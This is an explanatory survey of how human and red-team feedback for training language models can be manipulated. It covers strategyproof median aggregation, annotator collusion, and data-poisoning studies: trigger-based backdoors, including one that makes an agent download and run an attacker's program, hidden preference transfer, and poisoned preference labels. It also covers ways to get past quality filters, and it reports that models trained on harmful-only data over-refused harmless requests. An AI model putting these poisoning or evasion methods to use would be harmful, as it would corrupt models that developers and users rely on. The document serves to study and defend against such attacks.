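1. Treat each answer as a candidate. Each labeler values their favorite at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and the rest at almost 0.
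2. A strategyproof training method then gives a strategyproof voting rule.
3. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory, a strategyproof rule under which three or more candidates can win must always follow the same voter.
4. Suppose that voter's favorite is A and second choice is B, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The rule picks A, which has a total value of 1, although B's total is almost k.

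A rule that only picks between two candidates does badly when everyone prefers a third. Picking a random voter's favorite can also do badly. If all the voters have different favorites but the same second choice, this rule never picks that second choice, even though nearly everyone would be happy with it.

This bound describes the worst-case loss, not the typical one. It also allows labelers to have any preferences and assumes that more of one answer always means less of another. Without those conditions, the loss from keeping labelers honest can be much smaller.

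### Five scores for one behavior

Suppose five annotators rate how bad a behavior is on a scale from 0 to 10, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own honest score. The developer will train the model to avoid any behavior with a final score above 4.5.

| | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| The highest scorer exaggerates | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 | 4.8 | 4 |
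| The two highest exaggerate | 2, 3, 4, 10, 10 | 5.8 | 4 |
| The three highest exaggerate | 2, 3, 10, 10, 10 | 7.0 | 10 |
| The true harm is 9, but nobody knows | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4.0 | 4 |

If the annotators' scores are averaged, one annotator who exaggerates is enough to get the behavior banned. The same exaggeration doesn't move the median, because an annotator whose score is already above the median can't raise it by reporting a higher one. Reporting a score below the median could only move it further from what they want.

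The median can still shift a little if an annotator lies about which side of it they are on. If the annotator whose honest score is 2 takes a bribe to report 10, the median rises from 4 to 5, while the mean rises to 5.6. As long as the liars are a minority, the median stays within the range of the honest scores.

*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) extends this to choices with several dimensions, where each person wants the outcome closest to their own ideal point. The natural rule takes the median separately in each dimension. Jia proved that, for three or more people, this rule has the best worst-case guarantee of any strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike. Under it, the total distance from people's ideal points is never more than about 1.55 times the minimum.

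### A median rule for training

Kleine Buening and colleagues' proposed method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, applies the median to labelers' weights. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a person's labels.)

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from their labels.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across labelers, for every plausible combination.
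4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable of these medians.

The method requires that a policy be able to set each feature independently. For example, a chatbot could be brief or long-winded, and formal or casual, in any combination. If each feature can range from −1 to 1, the best policy sets a feature to 1 when its median weight is positive and to −1 when its median weight is negative. In effect, a majority vote decides each feature. Labelers in the majority already get what they want, and those in the minority can't change the result by exaggerating, so lying doesn't help anyone.

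With real labels, estimation errors can flip a median's sign, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. With high probability, a labeler can gain at most a constant times

κ · √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n)

by lying, where n is the number of labels per person, d is the number of features and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Collecting four times as many labels halves this limit. The factor κ is larger when a labeler's examples reveal little about some of the policies the learner could adopt. Labelers can't affect κ in this model because the developer picks the examples. A demonstrator who also supplied them could leave gaps on purpose and weaken the guarantee.

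The method's loss in average value has two parts, roughly proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n). Adding labelers reduces the first but increases the second. If the developer doubles the number of labelers, each one has to label about four times as many pairs to keep the second part from growing.

The first part also relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of labelers grows. This is true when opinions are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 90% of labelers mildly like a feature, with a weight of 1, and 10% find it very harmful, with a weight of −20. The mean is −1.1, so the feature does more harm than good overall, but the median is 1 however many people the developer asks, because using the median limits the influence of people who honestly have much more at stake as well as those who exaggerate.

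*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes other strategyproof options, such as a separate vote on each choice the deployed model will face. Such a vote counts only the direction of a person's preference, so exaggeration is again useless. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to another approach, which pays people so that honest answers earn more, even when nobody can check the truth directly.

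### Majorities and shared blind spots

The median fails completely once a majority colludes. In the table, three exaggerators raise the median to 10 but the mean only to 7.

Controlling most of the accounts may also be easier than recruiting most of the annotators. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training work, including accounts at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Someone who controls three of five accounts controls the median, so the developer needs contributor records and limits to know how many people are behind the accounts.

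No way of combining scores helps if all the annotators miss the same harm, as in the last row of the table. If only a few notice the harm, using the median makes the problem worse. If one of the five knew that the true harm was 9 and reported it, that score would have the same effect on the median as an exaggeration.

Screening annotators for agreement with researchers keeps out careless workers and some hostile ones, but it also favors people who overlook the same things the researchers do. OpenAI used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cutoff when it hired annotators for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

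### Do real annotators do this?

One objection is that annotators don't know how their labels will affect a model and have little reason to care. Most are paid by the task and never see the result. The proofs above assume that people understand the training method, and the attacker in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning* knows everything about it.

But *LLM Hypnosis* shows that a person can influence a model without such knowledge. Its simulated attacker used only ordinary prompts and up or down votes. The model's scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. For invented facts, the effect reached only 16% even when half of 10,000 training examples were poisoned. An insecure coding habit was much easier to teach.

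People also manipulate feedback when they have something to gain. Bursztein (2018), who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote that the most common poisoning attack his team saw was "model skewing", in which attackers feed a classifier training data that shifts its boundary between good and bad. Spammers profit directly when a filter changes, but paid annotators usually don't profit from changing the model they train. There seems to be no documented case of a paid annotator misreporting preferences to steer a commercial chatbot, though such a case would be hard to detect.

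The evidence of careless feedback is stronger. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by *Inc.* magazine, reported that contributors to a Scale AI program for training Google's models submitted gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT-like models between March 2023 and April 2024. Many still got paid, and the contributors seem to have been motivated by money rather than a wish to change the model.

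The errors in careless labels don't always cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that annotators' inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions in two public datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some of those annotators may have held real but unsettled views, so the verdicts without them aren't necessarily more accurate. Using the median would not have prevented these reversals, because the median of yes-or-no labels is the majority verdict.

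## Where red-team data comes from and how its sources can be checked

*Red-team data* consists of attacks and harmful exchanges that testers, users or models produce. Developers collect much of it to find weaknesses and later reuse it for safety training, so whoever supplied it becomes a demonstrator. Eighteen altered submissions were enough to mislead a jailbreak filter. A developer can limit one person's influence only if it knows which examples came from that person. Median scoring, for example, fails when one person runs most of the accounts.

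### Who chooses the attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 US crowdworkers to make chatbots behave badly. The workers chose the topics and wording, and at each turn they picked the more harmful of two chatbot replies, so the same worker controlled both the prompt and the label. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined. It used the workers' picks to train a model that scores replies for harmlessness, and used that model to make its chatbots safer.

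About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of more than 600 each. The others averaged about 28. Anthropic paid by the task, which rewarded speed, and some workers used templates, such as asking for an insulting term for one group after another. The researchers could count each worker's attacks but knew little else about them. A survey of 115 workers covered age, education and similar traits, but the data collection was anonymous, so nobody could link the answers to the attacks.

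In public contests and bug bounties, entrants choose how to reach a target set by the organizer. The organizer has to identify whoever collects a prize, but not necessarily everyone whose attempts end up in the data. Anthropic's test of rapid retraining used prompts from invited attackers.

User logs are a third source. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) used them in *WildTeaming at Scale* to build WildJailbreak, a public set of 262,000 prompts with responses.

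1. They took prompts that a moderation tool had flagged in two public collections of chatbot conversations, and kept about 16,850 that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model.
2. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics, such as role-play. GPT-4 then found 105,438 uses of tactics in the full set, which clustering reduced to 5,688 distinct ones.
3. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 harmful requests in 13 risk categories, and a language model disguised them with two to seven tactics each.
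4. The researchers had models write harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, both plain and disguised.

Users supplied the tactics, and models generated the requests and their wording. If the tactics came up equally often, a tactic that a single user invented would appear in about 65 harmful prompts and about 60 harmless ones, so its presence alone wouldn't mark a prompt as harmful. The harmless half of the set makes it harder for a user to plant a misleading feature.

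Models can also write the bad answers. Chae, Jin and Kim (2025), in *From Threat to Tool*, attacked safety-trained models to obtain rejected answers for preference training, and kept only the pairs whose labels matched a safety classifier's output. No human annotator took part, so the classifier's blind spots affected which pairs were used to train the learner.

Developers disclose some of their sources. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed where it gets the jailbreaks it uses to update its filters. To judge how much influence one contributor could have, an outsider would also need a count of training examples per contributor, like the one in the 2022 paper.

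### How many poisoned examples it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples. They planted a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Their trigger made the model write gibberish.

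They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text, as developers usually do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

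A second set of experiments used data more like red-team data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a chatbot, on harmful questions. Half were paired with refusals, and the other half contained trigger words and were paired with harmful answers. They mixed these with between 1,000 and 100,000 harmless examples. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and a hundredfold increase in harmless data made little difference. Without the trigger, the chatbot still refused harmful questions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern.

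This is likely because clean examples never contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't contradict what the model has learned about it. Larger models may also need fewer poisoned examples. In *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behavior more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data.

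Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoors didn't survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product, but the team left open whether others could. In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor can survive it. They trained three small models from scratch on data containing 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's machines. When the trigger appeared, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program.

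The attack worked at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0% of test prompts after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after preference training on safety data, and 92.7% at the end of training. It still worked occasionally at a poison rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

In all these attacks, the attacker used hidden triggers and wrote the bad behavior into the data, so applying the results to a demonstrator who only selects real, correctly labeled attacks is extrapolation. The closest analogy is misleading data about a rare subject, such as a little-known medicine. If the clean data contains almost nothing about it, a few hundred misleading examples might be enough to mislead the learner, however large the dataset is.

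For broader changes, the share of poisoned examples can matter more than their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to general questions. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target and trained other models on the rest. Those models began to name the target as their favorite. In tests with Catholicism as the target, 2,000 poisoned answers mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Clean answers evidently dilute a general preference, perhaps because they involve the same everyday questions, whereas they don't involve a secret trigger.

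The training method also affects how much bad data an attacker needs. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the worse answer as better. Training on 212 such items, or 0.5% of the data, lowered a reward model's accuracy at recognizing the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the word was present. But the attacker had to poison about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 items, for the backdoor to carry over to the finished chatbot. Four contributors as prolific as Anthropic's top 50 could have supplied that many.

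### Records of who supplied what

*Provenance* is the record of who produced a piece of data, how they produced it, and what happened to it afterward. For red-team data, a useful record would identify the contributor, the original text, every model that rewrote it, and the training examples that came from it. Without this record, a developer might list GPT-4 as the author of a jailbreak whose central trick came from an anonymous user.

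Government guidance partly covers how to check the sources of training data. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from four countries advised organizations to track the origin of their training data in a signed log and to use checksums to detect altered files. NIST's taxonomy of attacks suggests that publishers of web datasets release cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone edits a file. The EU's AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they selected it, and to publish a summary of its content. For high-risk systems, the Act will require attention to the origin of data and, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning.

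A checksum shows that a file hasn't changed since the checksum was recorded, so a file that the contributor poisoned before then still passes. Verifying the contributor's identity has the same limitation. Suppose a verified tester submits 200 harmful prompts that all mention one lawful medicine. The name, date and labels are correct, but the record doesn't show why the tester chose those prompts.

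In a pool of 100,000 prompts, 200 mentions of a medicine are only 0.2% and might go unnoticed. Grouping the prompts by contributor makes the pattern easier to find, because it shows that all 200 came from one person who sent nothing else. A tester who specializes in pharmacy could honestly produce the same pattern, so the developer would still need to add harmless prompts about the medicine.

Records of model-written data need to include the instructions given to the model as well as its name. Draganov and colleagues used the same model to write their clean and poisoned answers, and the only difference was that for the poisoned ones it had a hidden instruction to love the target, so a record that named only the model would be identical for both.

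### Limits per contributor

If a developer has 100,000 red-team examples and lets each contributor supply at most 1%, one person can supply 1,000. If about 250 examples are enough to mislead the learner, that limit offers no protection. A percentage limit also lets each person supply more examples as the pool grows, so the limit has to be a fixed number of examples.

A limit of 100 per contributor stops any single contributor, but three coordinated accounts can supply 300. With a lower limit, colluders need more accounts, but filling the pool also takes more honest people.

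| Limit per contributor | Accounts needed to supply 250 examples | Contributors needed for 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 25 | 10,000 |

The threshold of 250 is only illustrative. It comes from experiments with gibberish and hidden triggers, and nobody has measured the threshold for misleading selections of red-team data. That threshold could be much higher, or it could be lower for a narrow target.

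A cap of 100 attacks per worker would have cut Anthropic's 2022 red-team dataset by at least two-thirds. The 50 most prolific workers supplied about 31,000 attacks, and the cap would have kept at most 5,000 of those. Some of these workers were also unusually good at finding weaknesses. A developer could keep all their attacks for testing the model and apply the cap only to the training data.

The limit must also cover the examples generated from each contributor's submissions. Rapid Response generates many variants of each jailbreak, so a limit on submissions alone would hardly restrict anyone. Accounts that share a payment method or device, or that send near-identical prompts, should count as one contributor until someone has checked them.

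Rando and Tramèr suggest splitting the work so that one annotator writes the prompt and another ranks the answers. An attacker would then need to control both annotators, or be lucky enough that a colluding annotator is assigned the right prompts. This would not stop poisoned examples whose labels are correct.

### Screening people and examples

*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes how researchers screened the annotators who gave separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. About 200 candidates took a test scored against the researchers' own answers, and the researchers kept 70, all with at least 90% accuracy. They then checked at least 10% of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels sampled.

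Checking agreement should catch careless work. But an annotator who mislabels 5% of items would usually pass with about 95% agreement, and 5% was enough for Rando and Tramèr's attack. A demonstrator who misleads only by choosing which examples to show could reach 100% agreement.

Stricter agreement rules would also reject honest people. When three reviewers rated the success of 1,000 of Anthropic's red-team attacks, their ratings and the original worker's agreed only weakly, scoring 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Disagreement is therefore poor evidence of bad faith. Screening can also change the verdicts, as Ghafouri and colleagues found when they removed inconsistent annotators.

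Developers often score training data for quality and discard the lowest-scoring part, but this can miss harmful examples written to score well. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 1,900 clean ones. When the poisoned examples were openly harmful, only 6 remained after the filter discarded 30% of the data. The researchers also had a model rewrite harmful examples until they scored well on quality while still pushing the learner toward harmful answers. All of these remained when the filter discarded half the data, and more than 90 remained when it discarded 90%.

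At that point the filter had left only about 200 examples, raising the share of poisoned examples from 5% to about 45%. The resulting Llama 2 model scored 3.30 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.55 without filtering. A model trained on clean data with the same filter scored 1.65.

This was ordinary training data, from which a developer is glad to remove anything harmful. In red-team data, the developer wants to keep the harmful examples, so filtering them out defeats the purpose. It is more useful to check whether those examples share a feature unrelated to the harm.

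An attack can be impossible to see in the data. Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defenses that work on the data alone, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, they told a language model exactly how the attack worked and asked it to remove suspicious answers. It caught some clues, such as the British term "bin liners" in a list of party supplies. In another, a model paraphrased every answer, changing "bin liners" to "trash bags".

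### Comparing models trained with and without a source

If screening can't find the problem in the data, a developer can train one model with the suspect source and one without, then compare them. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports such a comparison for a 7-billion-parameter model, which gave acceptable answers to more than 95% of the evaluation questions before further training. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. Its answers about its worldview and everyday relationships were also affected, so a developer who compared the two models only on car repair would have missed much of the change.

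The comparison shows a difference only if the test questions elicit it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Rando and Tramèr's reward models kept their normal accuracy on ordinary prompts even when 10% of the training data was poisoned.

Collusion makes this check less useful too. Suppose again that 250 poisoned examples are enough to cause the harm, and four colluding accounts supply 100 each. Removing any one account leaves 300, so the model behaves as badly as before and the check flags none of them. With only three accounts, removing any one would leave 200 and the harm would disappear. The developer should therefore leave out groups of similar contributors as well as individuals.

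Retraining a large model for every source would cost too much. Retraining a smaller model is cheaper but could understate the problem. Hu and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger with model size, succeeding on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion.

### Tests on harmless and unusual requests

Jiang and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on different parts of WildJailbreak, always together with ordinary instructions. The table compares training on the full mixture, which includes harmless requests that resemble attacks, with training on only the harmful part of WildJailbreak plus the ordinary instructions.

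| Test | Trained on everything | Trained on harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Refusals on XSTest's harmless questions | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks | 1.6% | 54.4% |

XSTest is a standard benchmark of plain questions that sound dangerous but aren't. A developer who relied on the first two tests might well prefer the second chatbot, which stopped more attacks and refused only slightly more harmless questions. The third test, with just 250 prompts, showed that this chatbot refused more than half of one kind of harmless request. Although nobody had poisoned the data, the chatbot learned to refuse an elaborate style because the bad examples shared it and no harmless examples did.

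Such tests work because the developer knows which features its bad examples share and can write harmless requests that share them. If the data is grouped by contributor, the developer can write harmless requests using the topics, names and formats that each large contributor used most often. This could also reveal a demonstrator who favors one medicine, but not a hidden preference with no visible connection to the data.

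For hidden preferences, the developer has to question the model more broadly. Draganov and colleagues had an automated auditor interview the model, and also asked the model directly about its favorite things. Both methods sometimes detected the attack, but they did worse when the model showed the preference only after a password. The researchers recommend combining provenance with audits of the whole dataset and the finished model.

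### Gaps that nobody intended

Even honest testers can leave the learner exposed to attacks they didn't try. Ganguli and colleagues found no requests for harmful computer code in their dataset, although the models had learned some Python. Staff members who tried the chatbots informally also got harmful answers by asking them to play a malevolent character, a tactic that didn't appear in the dataset. The workers who wrote the attacks got only a short list of example topics, because the researchers wanted to encourage creativity. More detailed instructions might have produced attacks involving code but made the other attacks more alike.

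Some workers also requested information they may not have been able to check, such as instructions for making a bomb. A worker without the relevant knowledge might pick the more alarming reply as the more harmful one over a reply that would work, and the learner would then train against the wrong reply.

Model-written attacks can cover far more cases, but they depend on the categories and tactics the models are given. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, 57.5% of jailbreaks succeeded against a learner trained on plain requests without jailbreaks. A learner trained on jailbreaks without plain requests complied with 20.8% of direct harmful requests in another benchmark, compared with 3.1% for one trained on the full mixture. Training on disguised requests didn't reliably generalize to plain ones, even though plain requests are easier to recognize.

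A hostile contributor can exploit such gaps. If a dataset has no examples about code, harmful or harmless, whoever supplies the first few hundred largely determines what the learner associates with code.

### Learning the behavior from text that marks it as bad

Developers, security experts and journalists publish examples of bad behavior with warnings attached. If this text enters a model's ordinary training data, does the model learn the warning or the behavior?

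Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on insecure code and then asked it to write programs for similar tasks.

| Training data | Programs with the insecure pattern |
|---|---|
| No further training | 16.7% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |
| Written descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Insecure code marked "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Insecure code without a warning | 83.3% |

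The model trained on warnings learned to write both the warning and the insecure code, and every one of its outputs included the warning. This makes sense for a model that learns to predict the next word, since "DO NOT USE" came just before insecure code in its training data. Telling the model to write secure code didn't help.

Enkhbayar describes the rates with and without warnings as statistically indistinguishable. But all the rates in the table are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 programs per condition. That would be too few to rule out a modest benefit from the warning. The study covers only code and one small model, but it does show that a warning can fail badly in this kind of training.

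Preference training and filters don't teach a model to predict the bad text in this way. The risk arises when someone reuses a red-team dataset as ordinary text, for example by posting it on a website that a developer later collects for pretraining. A provenance record that stays with the data and marks the examples as for avoidance only could prevent this.

Text that merely describes bad behavior can also affect how a model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

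Hu and colleagues found something similar with deliberately poisoned data. Documents, such as a note about a software update, that stated the harmful rule in ordinary prose usually worked better than sample conversations in which an assistant followed the rule. A filter for harmful chatbot exchanges would miss those documents.

Given these results, developers can keep raw attacks out of ordinary training text and add examples of the right response to the same situations, rather than hide their red-team findings. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the amount of text about good behavior mattered too, and Enkhbayar's model wrote less insecure code after training on secure examples.
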